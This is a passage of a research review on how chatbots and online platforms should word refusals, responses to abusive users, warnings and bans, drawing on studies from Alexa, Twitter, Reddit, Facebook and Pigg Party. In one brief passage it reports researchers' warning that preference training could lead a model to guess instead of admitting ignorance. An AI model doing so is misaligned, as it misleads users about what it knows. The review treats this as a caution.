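The results so far suggest only that people respond better to a refusal with a reason than to a bare one, even when the reason hints at disapproval. Participants in Wester's study found the bare refusal more frustrating than open criticism. Those in Zheng's study preferred explained refusals to direct ones, although a reason such as "this could enable harmful activities" implies something about the person asking.

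The benefit that Nahar and colleagues found is harder to apply to chats closed for abuse. Their refusals concerned missing knowledge, so both reasons placed the fault with the system. "I couldn't find sufficient relevant information" doesn't threaten the user's face. When a chat is closed because the user typed a dozen insults, giving that reason threatens the user's face even in the most neutral wording. It could still reduce anger by showing that the decision had a basis, or it could increase anger. We can't tell which from a study of factual questions about subjects such as health and law.

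None of these studies included an abusive user, and almost all of them covered single refusals rather than closed chats or suspended accounts. The participants in Zheng's study couldn't argue with the chatbot or escalate the exchange, because its replies were fixed in advance and the exchange ended after one turn.

### Why satisfaction can't be the goal

People in these studies were happiest when the system didn't refuse. In Zheng's study, participants with malicious motives rated their satisfaction with full compliance at about 5.4 out of 7, higher than either group rated any refusal. The study's coefficients imply that they also rated full compliance as more ethically appropriate than an explained refusal, at about 5.8 against 4.8. The harmless replies may account for much of that. But a company that chose its wording by satisfaction or ethics ratings would have a reason to stop refusing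 altogether.

Nahar and colleagues found a similar problem with false answers. Participants rated hallucinations as less accurate than correct answers, but were still more satisfied with a hallucination than with a refusal. Nahar and colleagues warn that a model trained on such preferences could learn to guess instead of admitting that it doesn't know.

AI raters are also biased, but differently from human raters. A follow-up study, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025), found that AI judges rated ethical refusals considerably more favourably than human users did, but found no such gap for technical refusals. A company that tested its messages only on AI judges could greatly overestimate how well users accept ethical refusals.

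Satisfaction with one reply is also a poor guide to what people think of the service. In Zheng's study, a direct refusal lowered willingness to use the chatbot again from 5.49 to 2.51, but people gave that rating immediately after a single reply. Nahar and colleagues asked for an overall evaluation after all 18 answers, including competence, trustworthiness and intention to use the system again. They found no significant difference between the group that saw no refusals and the groups that saw two or four, except among people with a strong dislike of uncertainty, who rated the systems that refused about 0.4 points lower on a five-point scale. A few irritating refusals among a dozen or more answers may not make most people stop using a service.

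How people rate a refusal may not predict what they do after it. One user could resent a blunt refusal but give up on a harmful plan. Another could find an explained refusal reasonable and rate it higher in a satisfaction survey, but use the explanation to reword the request until it gets through.

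## Experiments on how a machine should answer abuse

### How common abuse is

News outlets reported in November 2026 that a third of American chatbot users had sworn at or insulted a chatbot, a figure from the analytics company Searchable. According to the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал's *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ*, Searchable analysed 8 million messages exchanged with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between September 2025 and September 2026.

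NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* quotes the company's summary, which describes milder behaviour than the word "abuse" suggests. The 33% are people who swore at or insulted a chatbot at least once in the past year. About one in 520 of the words Americans typed or spoke to the chatbots was derogatory (19.1 per 10,000).

Searchable counted swear words and slurs, which is a crude way to find abuse. The 33% includes both people who lost their temper once and people who degrade an assistant every evening, and it may leave out people who are cruel without swearing. Anthropic's rule, which took effect on 12 November, covers only abuse that is "sustained and needless". The share of users who would break it is probably far below a third, but a word count can't measure it.

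Surveys differ widely on how many people verbally abuse chatbots. In one by Bitkom, a German industry association, 6% of 1,005 respondents said they had insulted a chatbot, according to heise online's *Men insult AI bots*. In another, by the company Tidio, most respondents had sworn at a chatbot at least once, and users were often polite and rude in the same conversation, according to TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT*. The difference in wording probably explains part of the gap, since people who swear at a chatbot may not think of it as an insult.

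*近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese report on Searchable's study, attributes 52% of the hostile messages to errors such as ignored instructions and invented answers, and 8% to safety refusals or lecturing. A refusal could still be more likely than an error to provoke hostility, because the figures don't account for how often each happened.

Users also got worse results when they swore. According to 24 Канал, 31% of their complaints were resolved and 35% of the errors stayed unfixed when they swore, compared with 41% and 24% when they calmly corrected the chatbot. (葉 gives 24% and 35% as the shares resolved, apparently confusing them with the unfixed errors.) People probably swear most about the errors that are hardest to fix, so the swearing may not have caused the difference.

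Nearly all the experiments on how to reply to abuse come from older research, which concerned a different kind of abuse. In *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019) searched 600,000 conversations with American customers for abusive keywords. About 5% contained abuse, most of it sexually explicit. The spreadsheet user, who is angry because a script keeps crashing, looks much more like the people in Searchable's data.

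### Volunteers and onlookers

For *Empathy Is All You Need* (2020), Hyojin Chin, Lebogang Wame Molefi and Mun Yong Yi assigned volunteers to threaten, insult or swear at a conversational agent. They compared replies that avoided the subject, showed empathy or counterattacked, and asked participants about their emotions, looking for ones known to reduce aggression. Chin and Yi's earlier work similarly aimed to make abusers feel something like guilt, in the hope that they would stop. In *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents’ Response Strategies against Offensive Users* (2021), Li, Soylu and Manning took two predictions from the 2020 study, that empathy should work better than plain avoidance and that counterattacking should make no difference.

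The weakness of this method is that volunteers who swear on instruction aren't angry, and they know that the researchers can identify them. Their guilt may not resemble that of someone who meant the abuse. Cercas Curry and Rieser make this objection to Chin and Yi's earlier study, and mention that another team's pilot with a similar set-up led to unnatural conversations.

Their own study asked onlookers instead. They condensed the abuse they had found into 109 typical lines and sent these to 12 assistants and chatbots, including Alexa and Siri, and to five adult chatbots for comparison. The systems gave 2,441 replies. Crowd workers then rated how appropriate the replies were, meaning how acceptable they would be in a workplace. The table shows average ratings for seven kinds of reply, on a scale from 0 to 1.

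| Reply | Overall | After questions about gender or sexuality | After sexualised comments | After sexualised insults | After sexual demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| No answer | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Joke | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.40 | None given | 0.43 |
| Chastising | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Avoiding a direct answer | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
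| Flirting | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Insulting back | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Raters were more accepting of the machine chastising a user when the abuse was worse. Of twelve kinds of reply, chastising ranked eighth when the user asked a question such as "Are you gay?" but third when the user made a sexualised insult. Polite refusal ranked above chastising for every type of user message.

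Scores differed most by age for jokes. Raters aged 45 and over gave them 0.31, their lowest score for any kind of reply, while younger groups gave them between 0.43 and 0.45. The youngest raters, aged 18 to 24, gave evasive replies such as "I don't know" lower scores than older raters did. Every age group scored chastising between 0.42 and 0.45, and men and women didn't differ significantly on any kind of reply. These comparisons include only 190 raters, because the others had not given usable details about themselves or had failed the quality checks.

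The differences in the table are small compared with the disagreement between individual raters, and the categories are loose. The published example of chastising, a reply to "Do you like porn?", is closer to sarcasm than to condemnation. The bot says it's about time the user took an interest in its feelings.

Cercas Curry and Rieser also removed raters who mostly gave high marks to the adult chatbots' sexual replies. This is a sensible way to catch people who click at random, but it may also have removed the raters most like the abusers. The ratings therefore reflect how a machine's reply looks to a respectable third party. The researchers wanted the final test to come from people actually talking to the system.

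### Real users who weren't told to be rude

The Alexa Prize, a competition that Amazon runs for university teams, provided that test. Customers who said "let's chat" to an Alexa device reached one of the competing chatbots at random. They didn't have to give their names, and some were offensive to the chatbot of their own accord.

Paranjape, See and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Generation Meets Real People*, tried eight replies to offensive remarks on Chirpy Cardinal, Stanford University's entry. Li, Soylu and Manning, who had all worked on Chirpy Cardinal, then ran a larger test of the same eight replies between May and August 2020, and collected 13,276 offensive conversations. Each bot checked what the user said against known offensive phrases and answered from a script:

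- Avoidance politely declines the subject: "I'd rather not talk about that."
- The "why" reply asks "Why did you say that?"
- The critical reply points out that the remark was inappropriate, for example "That is a very suggestive thing to say", and suggests moving on.
- The empathetic reply sympathises with the user's wish to discuss the subject: "If I could talk about it I would, but I really can't."

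The critical and empathetic replies always ended with a question on a new topic, such as "So, who's your favorite musician?" The researchers tested avoidance with and without such a question. They also tested avoidance and the "why" reply with and without the user's name, if the user had given it.

Both teams measured re-offence within the same conversation:

re-offence rate = conversations with another offensive remark after the reply ÷ all conversations that received that reply

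Li, Soylu and Manning added two measures. For users who offended again, they counted the turns until the next offence. For everyone else, they counted the turns until the conversation ended.

Suppose a user insults the bot, and it declines the subject and asks about musicians. The user names a singer, answers a question about guitars, and insults the bot again on the third turn. This counts as a re-offence with a gap of three turns. Two other users get the same reply. One chats pleasantly for twelve more turns, and the other leaves at once in disgust. Neither insults the bot again, so the re-offence rate is one in three, and only the length of the conversation distinguishes the user who left from the one who stayed.

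The rates in the two tests were as follows:

| Reply | Paranjape and colleagues | Li, Soylu and Manning |
|---|---|---|
| Why | 52% | 95% |
| Why, with name | 64% | 95% |
| Avoidance | 55% | 92% |
| Avoidance, with name | 39% | 94% |
| Avoidance and new topic | 58% | 47% |
| Avoidance and new topic, with name | 35% | 41% |
| Critical and new topic | 57% | 47% |
| Empathetic and new topic | 46% | 43% |

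In the larger test, introducing a new topic halved re-offence. After plain avoidance ("I'd rather not talk about that"), 92% of users offended again, nearly always on their very next turn, and the other 8% ended the conversation after about one more turn. With a new topic, users who didn't offend again stayed for 13.5 turns on average. The lower rate is more impressive because longer conversations give people more chances to offend.

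The smaller test found no such benefit: 55% of users re-offended after plain avoidance and 58% after avoidance with a new topic. Li, Soylu and Manning don't discuss the conflict. Their trigger was stricter, built from the 500 most common overtly offensive remarks, so their users may have been a rougher group. But that should have raised re-offence after every reply, and re-offence after avoidance with a new topic was lower than in the smaller test. Something else about the bot or its users must have changed, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

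### What criticism did

The most useful comparison for punitive and neutral framing is between the critical reply and avoidance with a new topic, because both decline the subject and offer a way to continue. Their results differed little in both tests. Re-offence was 57% with criticism and 58% without it in the smaller test, and 47% either way in the larger one. Given the larger test's sample sizes, the true effect of criticism could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 percentage points less re-offence to 4 points more, so a big effect in either direction is unlikely.

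The result fits deterrence theory better than reactance or defiance theory, but the criticism was very mild. "That is a very suggestive thing to say" criticizes the remark rather than the user, and "I don't think we should be talking about that" implies that the machine and the user share responsibility. Nobody tested a reply that rejects the person, such as "You are disgusting", which could do much worse.

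In the larger test, re-offence was about 3.5 points lower with empathy than with avoidance, but Li, Soylu and Manning caution that this difference isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons they made. In the smaller test the gap was 12 points, with margins of nearly 5 points on each figure. The direction matches what Chin and colleagues found with volunteers, though "If I could talk about it I would" is an odd way to express empathy, and a different script might do better or worse.

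Asking users why they said something did badly in the larger test. This result fits poorly with procedural justice theory, which values giving people a chance to explain themselves. Li, Soylu and Manning conclude that the question prompts users to repeat the abuse. They may have overestimated the problem, because they counted any remark containing an offensive phrase. A user who answered honestly, "I called you stupid because you got it wrong", could count as offending again.

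The reply that combined the user's name with a new topic had the lowest re-offence rate in both tests. People who give a chatbot their name may be more cooperative to begin with, but that can't be the whole explanation, because adding the name to the "why" question raised re-offence from 52% to 64% in the smaller test. Paranjape and colleagues suggest that the name prompts people to defend themselves when the bot has just challenged them.

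### Approval and effect

Onlookers rated polite refusal highest, but in the larger Alexa test, changing the subject did more to stop the abuse than any other reply. Onlookers ranked intentionally changing the subject only sixth. The closest match to polite refusal in the Alexa tests was plain avoidance, after which 92% of users in the larger test offended again.

The two groups were judging different things. Onlookers were in effect judging whether the machine had behaved properly, and a dignified refusal looks proper. The person in the conversation has to decide what to say next, and a polite refusal with nothing after it doesn't help them do that. Silence is awkward in a voice conversation, so repeating the insult may be the easiest way to fill it.

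A company could need evidence both on whether a reply reduces abuse and on how onlookers judge it. Screenshots of an assistant's replies circulate, and onlookers will judge the company by them even if the replies reduce abuse. But a reply that only looks good to onlookers shouldn't count as a way to reduce abuse.

Applying the Alexa results to the spreadsheet user takes some care, because somebody whose script has crashed three times would be furious if the assistant asked about their favourite musician. The equivalent of a new topic is probably a specific next step on the task, such as "Paste the error text and I'll start from there." Chirpy Cardinal treated criticism of its abilities separately from other abuse. When a user called it not very smart, it acknowledged their frustration and promised to keep improving. This kind of criticism is the closest to today's complaints, but Paranjape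 and colleagues published no re-offence rate for it.

### Withdrawal without words

The Alexa bots always kept talking. Li, Soylu and Manning had to keep customer satisfaction in mind under the competition's rules, and they couldn't test love withdrawal, a parenting technique in which the adult turns cold after bad behaviour.

Researchers in South Korea tested withdrawal as a response to abuse with Shelly, a tortoise robot for groups of children. When a child hit Shelly, it pulled into its shell and stopped playing for a while. A medium-length withdrawal reduced the hitting more than a short or a long one. A short withdrawal probably becomes part of the game, because hitting the tortoise makes it do something funny. A long one gives children little reason to wait.

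Shelly withdrew without explanation or blame, but did so immediately after being hit, so even a small child could connect the two. A bare "This chat has ended" after a dozen insults makes the connection less obvious, particularly if the user thinks the dispute is about a broken script. The withdrawal is also very short if the user can open a new chat immediately. If adults respond as the children did, a pause of a few minutes might discourage abuse better than an instant restart or a permanent ban. Children's behavior with a toy is limited evidence for this, and children who hit Shelly also spoiled the game for their friends, which has no parallel in a private chat.

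### Does deflection tolerate harassment?

More than half of the offensive remarks in the larger Alexa test were sexual, and Li, Soylu and Manning suggest that Alexa's default female voice may be one reason. In a 2019 report, UNESCO objected to how assistants with female personas answered such remarks. According to Cercas Curry and Rieser's summary, UNESCO argued that submissive and flirtatious replies reinforce the idea that women are subservient.

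The objection was well founded, given how assistants behaved at the time. In the replies that Cercas Curry and Rieser collected in 2018, Alexa refused politely only 2% of the time and Microsoft's Cortana 17%. The commercial assistants mostly played along, joked or said they didn't know. Their replies also barely changed when the researchers repeated the abuse.

A version of the objection to flirtation also applies to deflection. Li, Soylu and Manning warn that if a bot never points out that a remark was inappropriate, users may come to believe that such remarks will go unnoticed in the real world too. This warning counts against their own results. A female voice that answers a sexual remark with "If I could talk about it I would" and then apologises for the disappointment has one of the lowest re-offence rates. But that reply also implies that the remark was welcome and that only an outside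 rule prevented an answer. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) likewise cautions that a strategy can lower re-offence rates and still fall short.

A firm boundary that doesn't insult the user would meet much of this objection. The assistant could reply: "That was a sexual insult, and I don't respond to those. We can go back to the playlist." Unlike deflection, this reply names the conduct, and it presents the refusal as the assistant's settled position, without apology. The closest reply anyone tried on real users was the critical one in the Alexa tests, which led to about as much re-offence as deflection did. On that evidence, a company loses little or nothing by naming the harassment.

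Critics who share Feinberg's view of punishment would still want open condemnation. Onlookers, however, rated polite refusal above chastising, even after sexualised insults. Polite refusal was their favourite reply, but it doesn't fully satisfy the critics' objection, because the published example, "That is not something I feel compelled to answer", sets a limit without acknowledging that anything was wrong.

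No wording of the reply addresses the rest of the complaint, that a female persona stays cheerful and available however people treat it. The Alexa researchers measured what users said later in the same conversation, but UNESCO is concerned with how people treat women afterwards, and testing that would require following users beyond the chat. A company could avoid part of the problem by not giving its assistant a female voice by default.

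## Field studies of warnings and bans on online platforms

The Alexa researchers lost track of users when the conversation ended. On Facebook, Reddit or Twitter (now X), people often keep one account for years and post in public, so researchers can check whether someone who received a notice broke the rules again a month later, or stopped posting. They also have plenty of sanctions to study. Moderation removes a fifth of all posts on Reddit, as Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) report in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*

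Moderators choose whom to warn and what to write, which makes the effect of the wording hard to isolate. If people who got a friendly notice behave better afterwards, the reason may be that moderators were friendlier to people who had made an innocent mistake. Random assignment avoids this problem, but few of the platform studies used it, and even fewer varied the wording.

### Warning people that they may be suspended

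*Short of Suspension*, by Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues, reports a well-known experiment on warnings. In the summer of 2020, the researchers found 4,327 Twitter users who regularly used hateful language and followed someone Twitter had just suspended. They randomly assigned each user to receive one of six public warnings or no message. The warnings came from accounts the researchers had created, each with about 100 followers.

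Every warning named the suspended account and said the sender suspected hateful language was the reason. The rest of the text came in three pairs, designed to make suspension seem more or less costly, the threat more or less credible, and the warning more or less legitimate. NYU’s Center for Social Media and Politics' *Warnings May Reduce Hate Speech on Twitter, New Study Finds* (2021) quotes three of them:

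- A mild threat: "If you continue to use hate speech, you might get suspended temporarily."
- A costly threat: "you might lose your posts, friends and followers, and not get your account back."
- A polite warning, which began "I understand that you have every right to express yourself" and asked the user to keep in mind that hate speech can lead to suspension.

In the week after the warning, the hateful share of warned users' tweets fell by 0.7 percentage points from about 7%, a relative drop of roughly 10%. For someone who tweeted eight times a day, the sample average, this is a drop from about 3.9 hateful tweets a week to 3.5. A month after the warning, the effect had gone.

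The polite warning seemed to work best, with a 15 to 20% drop in hate speech, and Popular Science reported the result under the headline *Polite warnings are surprisingly good at reducing hate speech on social media*. The evidence that politeness helps is weaker than the headline suggests. Yildirim and colleagues had predicted that the stronger version of each pair would work better than the weaker one, but none of the three predictions received statistical support. The experiment establishes that a warning works better than no warning, at least for a week, but provides only a hint that politeness adds to the effect.

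Even if the hint is right, politeness may not be the reason. In the less legitimate version, the sender admitted to not knowing much about Twitter, so the two versions also differed in how competent the sender seemed. The two threats are also more accusatory than the polite warning, because "if you continue to use hate speech" implies that readers already do. The polite warning also begins by acknowledging the user's freedom to speak, which should make people less resistant according to reactance theory. The two threats are stern but don't condemn anyone, so we can't infer from them how a punitive warning would have done.

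The two warnings about what users stood to lose had the least effect, and neither was distinguishable from no effect on its own. This fits Nagin's conclusion that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. It also fits a simpler explanation from Joshua Tucker, one of the researchers, who told Popular Science that perhaps all that matters is that people realise somebody is watching.

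More than 200 users replied to the warnings. Some were angry and insisted on their right to say what they liked, while others wanted to know which of their tweets had prompted the warning. A warning that identified the tweets would have answered that question.

Yildirim and colleagues found that warned users did not become more hateful on average than unwarned users in any of their tests. This counts against the prediction from reactance and defiance theory that warnings can backfire. However, the warnings came from strangers who had no power to suspend anyone, and the researchers caution that people might react differently to a warning from Twitter itself.

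### One message for offenders and victims

*Reducing Sexual Predation and Victimization Through Warnings and Awareness among High-Risk Users* (Takano, Nishiguchi and Toriumi, 2025) tested a notice on people whom a model had flagged, not people caught doing something wrong. They were players on Pigg Party, a Japanese app popular with teenage girls, where players chat through avatars. The model predicted which players were likely to break the rules against sexual grooming and which were likely to be targeted. For 138 days in 2022, the app messaged up to 200 of the highest-risk players each day, 12,842 in all. A control group of 12,844 players at equal risk got no message.

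The model couldn't distinguish predators from victims, because a child whom a predator has persuaded to send photos is also breaking the rules. Everyone therefore got the same message, which began "Your way of playing may involve you in trouble". It explained that the app sent it to players whose usage resembled that of people who had been involved in trouble before, and listed three rules: don't share or ask for contact details, don't arrange to meet, and don't send pictures of yourself.

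The table compares the rate of rule violations among players who got the message with the rate in the control group. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences. The app's data had no reliable record of gender, so the researchers used the avatar's gender.

| Days after the message | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| 1–14 | −22%* | −11% |
| 15–28 | −16%* | +8% |
| 29–56 | −11%* | +1% |
| 57–84 | −14%* | −2% |
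| 85–112 | −5% | +10% |
| 113–140 | −8% | −4% |
| 141–168 | −6% | −4% |

One short message made a difference for twelve weeks, which is a long time. Women who received it also used the chat functions less at night, when most violations happen, but it didn't measurably reduce the number of days on which people used the app. A second message worked for only four weeks, and a third had no significant effect. Either people had got used to the message, or the players who kept being flagged were the least open to persuasion.

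Takano and colleagues suggest that women responded because they are more often the victims and so found the advice useful, while men who were looking for children to contact did not. A gentle notice that accuses nobody may help people who want to avoid trouble but do little about people who are seeking it. However, the trial included only about half as many men as women, so it could have missed a small effect on men. Nobody knows whether a sterner message would have worked better on them, because the app's operator wanted to contact as few players as possible and allowed only one text.

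This is the platform trial most relevant to an AI company dealing with users flagged as risky. The message had to be acceptable to a predator, a victim and a player the model had misclassified. It did this by stating why the system had sent it and leaving out any judgment of the reader.

### Explained removals and fairness

Platform researchers have studied explanations more than any other part of a notice. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) used a sample of 32 million Reddit posts to study how the explanations users received related to what they posted later. Many of the explanations taught users about a community's norms, and users who received explanations had fewer posts removed afterwards.

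Explaining removals is correlated with fewer future violations, but later papers sometimes cite the finding as causal. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025), for example, says that explaining removals has been shown to reduce future violations. Communities whose moderators explain removals may also have clearer rules and friendlier members, and moderators may not explain removals to obvious trolls.

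When Jhaver and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after their posts were removed, 37% didn't understand why and only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to think the removal fair and to say they would post again. A notice can be neutral in tone and still tell the user almost nothing. An interviewee in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) complains that TikTok's notices say a post violated the Community Guidelines without saying which one.

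People whose posts Facebook had taken down were less likely to post violating content again if they thought the process had been fair, as procedural justice theory predicts. In *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter*, Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues surveyed 10,487 people who had broken Twitter's rules and found the same pattern, but the association was weak. Both results are correlations, and people who generally respect rules will probably find enforcement fairer and also offend less.

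In a randomised experiment on Facebook, users who received a message emphasising the fairness of the platform's procedures went on to post less violating content than users who received no message. Telling people about a fair process can therefore improve their behaviour, but Tucker's explanation would also fit this result, since any message might have reminded people that Facebook was paying attention. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed a third group who received a message with no mention of fairness.

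Removing a post may change its author's behaviour whatever the notice says. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2023), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, studied 412 million Facebook comments. They compared comments just above the score at which an automated system acts with comments just below it. The two groups are very similar, so this method, called a regression discontinuity design, comes close to a random experiment. Deleting comments reduced later rule-breaking. Jiménez-Durán (2021), in *The Economics of Content Moderation*, found no such effect for hate speech on Twitter. Randomly reporting hateful posts made Twitter more likely to remove them, but it didn't change how likely their authors were to post hate again. A report only raises the chance of removal, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. People who post hate may also be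 harder to discourage than people who lose their temper in a comment thread.

### Who sends the notice

*Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of the wording itself. It covers 11.8 million removal notices on Reddit from 2021 to 2025, which came from bots, individual moderators' accounts, and "modteam" accounts that a community's moderators share.

Zhou and colleagues estimated the probability that each user had withdrawn, meaning that they posted far less afterwards, and the probability that they had resisted, meaning that moderators kept having to remove their posts. Compliance is whatever remains:

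compliance = (1 − withdrawal) × (1 − resistance)

A user with a 10% probability of having withdrawn and a 5% probability of having resisted would score 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86%. A notice that drives people away lowers this score, even though it can improve the re-offence rate.

Average compliance was 4.5 percentage points higher after a bot's notice than after one from an individual moderator, and 7.8 points higher than after one from a modteam account. Few users in any group resisted, so most of the difference came from fewer users withdrawing after a bot's notice. Zhou and colleagues call this an impersonality advantage. They argue that people see a bot's notice as the routine application of a rule but feel judged by a notice from a person. Compliance may be lowest after modteam notices because users can't tell whether they are dealing with a person and so see little point in appealing.

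The gap between bots and humans may partly reflect the cases they handle, since bots deal with the easy ones, such as a missing tag in a title. The gap persisted within every category of violation and was widest for harmful or illegal content. But even within a category, bots catch what a simple rule can detect and leave the more arguable cases to humans. Bots' notices probably also arrive sooner, and deterrence theorists would expect speed to help.

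Zhou and colleagues also measured the language of the notices with software that counts types of words. Users resisted less after notices that had a warm tone or explained causes, and more after long ones. A notice should probably give the reason and nothing more, though moderators may also write longer notices to people who are already being difficult. The link between length and resistance was more than four times as strong for harmful or illegal content as for account problems.

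Addressing the user directly in positive terms was associated with slightly less withdrawal but more resistance, particularly after serious violations. Perhaps users find a cheerful "you" insincere when the subject is serious.

For harmful or illegal content, few features of the wording were correlated with better behaviour. Average compliance was 77%, compared with 88% for formatting mistakes. Zhou and colleagues conclude that notices can stop the people who post such content but can't easily change them. These findings are correlational too, and with almost 12 million notices, even trivial differences become statistically significant.

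### Meta's change of policy

In February 2023, Meta changed Facebook's penalty system to rely more on explanation and less on quick restrictions. Bickert (2023), in *How We're Improving Facebook's Penalty System*, writes that the old system quickly imposed long penalties, such as 30-day blocks on posting. Under the new system, restrictions typically begin at the seventh violation, after a series of warnings and explanations. Serious violations, such as terrorism and child exploitation, still have immediate consequences.

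Meta said it made the change because long blocks frustrated people who had made honest mistakes and didn't teach them the rules. It added that some people had done nothing wrong. For example, a person might joke "I'm on my way to kidnap you" before taking a friend to dinner. Meta said the blocks could also help determined offenders, because someone who can't post for a month isn't collecting violations, so Meta takes longer to notice a pattern. The Oversight Board (2023), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, had pressed for the change and welcomed it. The Board had long complained that the penalties could be disproportionate and opaque.

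Meta's main figure is that nearly 80% of users with few strikes don't violate its policies again within 60 days. Bickert takes this to mean that most people respond well to a warning and an explanation, but the figure doesn't establish that because there is no comparison group. People with few strikes by definition seldom break the rules, and most of them might have gone 60 days without another violation after a 30-day block, or after no message at all.

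Meta also made its penalties milder at the same time, so later figures couldn't isolate the effect of the explanations.

### Bans and what people do next

A ban's effects are hard to judge because it removes the offender from view. After Reddit banned many communities at once, some of their former members became more toxic elsewhere on the site, according to *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024). Many of these resentful users didn't post any more than before, so they did less damage than their tone suggests. Sherman's theory allows for users to react differently to the same ban.

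*The Big Ban Theory* (2026), a collection of data on Reddit's interventions, includes cases where members moved to Voat, a similar site, and rebuilt the communities Reddit had closed, often under the same usernames. Each of these departures would appear as an improvement in Reddit's own figures.

### Signs in emergency departments

An offline trial tested information given to people before they had done anything wrong. The Design Council, a British charity, worked with England's Department of Health to reduce aggression in hospital emergency departments, known in Britain as A&E. The design studio PearsonLloyd produced signs, leaflets and screens that explained each stage of a patient's visit and did not mention bad behaviour. PearsonLloyd's *A Better A&E* describes the aim as answering people's questions and telling them what to expect.

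Two hospitals, one in Southampton and one in London, tried the designs. The evaluators surveyed patients and staff before the signs went up and again a year later, and collected data from similar hospitals without them. Design Council's *Impact evaluation findings summary* reports these changes:

| Behaviour | Change |
|---|---|
| Threatening body language or behaviour | −50% |
| Raised voices and shouting | −25% |
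| Offensive language or swearing | −23% |
| Uncooperative behaviour | −2% |

Three quarters of patients said the signs made the wait less frustrating, and the share who felt that staff had forgotten them fell from 17% to 9%. Serious violence was too rare to measure.

The results can't be attributed to the signs alone, because the same hospitals also introduced a programme that helped staff reflect on how they dealt with angry patients, and the evaluation measured the two together. With only two hospitals, a change of management or a quieter winter could also have affected the results, and the summary doesn't give the comparison hospitals' figures alongside them.

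Efrat-Treister, Moriah and Rafaeli (2020), in *The effect of waiting on aggressive tendencies toward emergency department staff*, tested information without the staff programme. The hospital they studied put up signs and handed out pamphlets about waiting times for two weeks, then removed them, and the researchers surveyed 328 people over the four weeks of the study. They concluded that information can reduce aggressive tendencies but may also backfire. One possible explanation is that patients who wait longer than the stated time have a new grievance.

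The spreadsheet user is in much the same position as a patient who has waited for hours without news. Telling the user "This will work now" for the third time is like showing the patient a sign with the wrong waiting time. By the third crash, an assistant that said what it had tried, what it suspected and what it needed next might have prevented most of the insults.

### How much applies to chatbots

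The platform results apply best to warnings about a user's account. A warning email from OpenAI or Anthropic resembles the Twitter and Pigg Party messages because it goes to a person with a lasting account, refers to a pattern of conduct, and comes from a company that can suspend the account if the conduct continues. Based on those results, such a warning should reduce violations for between a week and three months and is unlikely to provoke a general backlash.

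A Twitter user who ignores a warning can lose years of posts and followers, while the spreadsheet user whose chat is closed loses one conversation and can start another in seconds. This difference may matter less than it seems, since the Twitter warnings that stressed these losses had the least effect. But if warnings work by reminding people that somebody is watching and may act, closing a chat will soon lose that effect if no further action follows.

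Chatbot conversations also lack an audience, so an explanation in a private chat can teach only the person it addresses. Yildirim and colleagues publicly warned users that someone they had chosen to follow had been suspended, and doubted that news of a stranger's suspension would work as well. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) found that Reddit users who saw the explanation for someone else's removal went on to participate more.

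The studies of perceived fairness probably overstate how well an explanation would work on people who abuse a chatbot. Most people can see why a platform forbids hate speech or grooming, even if they break the rule, because another person gets hurt. Someone who has sworn at a program may not think anyone was hurt, and might find an explanation that cites the rule absurd. The studies are a better guide to risky requests, such as one for help reading a partner's messages, where the victim is a person outside the conversation.

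Chatbot users can also leave more easily. Users who moved from Reddit to Voat had to rebuild their communities there, but a chatbot user who is scolded can paste the same request into a competing app.

The impersonality advantage could help AI companies, since all their in-chat notices come from machines, but an assistant is less impersonal than a Reddit bot. The bot is a stranger that appears once to quote a rule, while an assistant may have been chatting in the first person for an hour, so a user could well take its rebuke personally. If Zhou and colleagues are right about why bots do better, the notice that ends a chat should come from the interface and not in the assistant's own voice.

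## Users who are flagged by mistake

The number of users flagged by mistake depends on both how accurate the flagging system is and how rare real violations are.

### How many flags are correct

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 1,000 are violators. Its detector catches 90% of the violators and wrongly flags only 0.5% of everyone else. The numbers are invented, but most people would call this a good detector. It flags 900 violators and 4,995 of the 999,000 innocent users, so the share of its flags that are correct is

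900 ÷ (900 + 4,995) ≈ 15%

About 85 of every 100 notices go to innocent users. There are 999 innocent users for every violator, so even a tiny error rate among them produces more flags than the violators do. If a tenth of all users were violators, about 95% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

The company could run a second, equally accurate check on everyone the first one flagged, and act only on users flagged by both. If the second check's errors are independent of the first's, it flags 810 of the 900 violators and only about 25 of the 4,995 innocent users. The share of correct flags rises to 810 ÷ 835, or about 97%, but the company now misses 190 violators instead of 100.

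Real checks rarely achieve this because the second check tends to repeat the first one's mistakes. In the earlier example, a person pasted in a dozen abusive comments to test a comment filter, and a second model reading that transcript would see the same insults. If the second check repeats the mistake for one in five of the innocent users who were flagged, it confirms 999 mistaken flags, and only 45% of confirmed flags are correct. If it repeats half of the mistakes, the figure is about 24%.

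A second check helps most when it uses information the first check didn't, such as the account's history or the user's explanation. An appeal provides such information, but only after the first notice has gone out.

### When blame would pay

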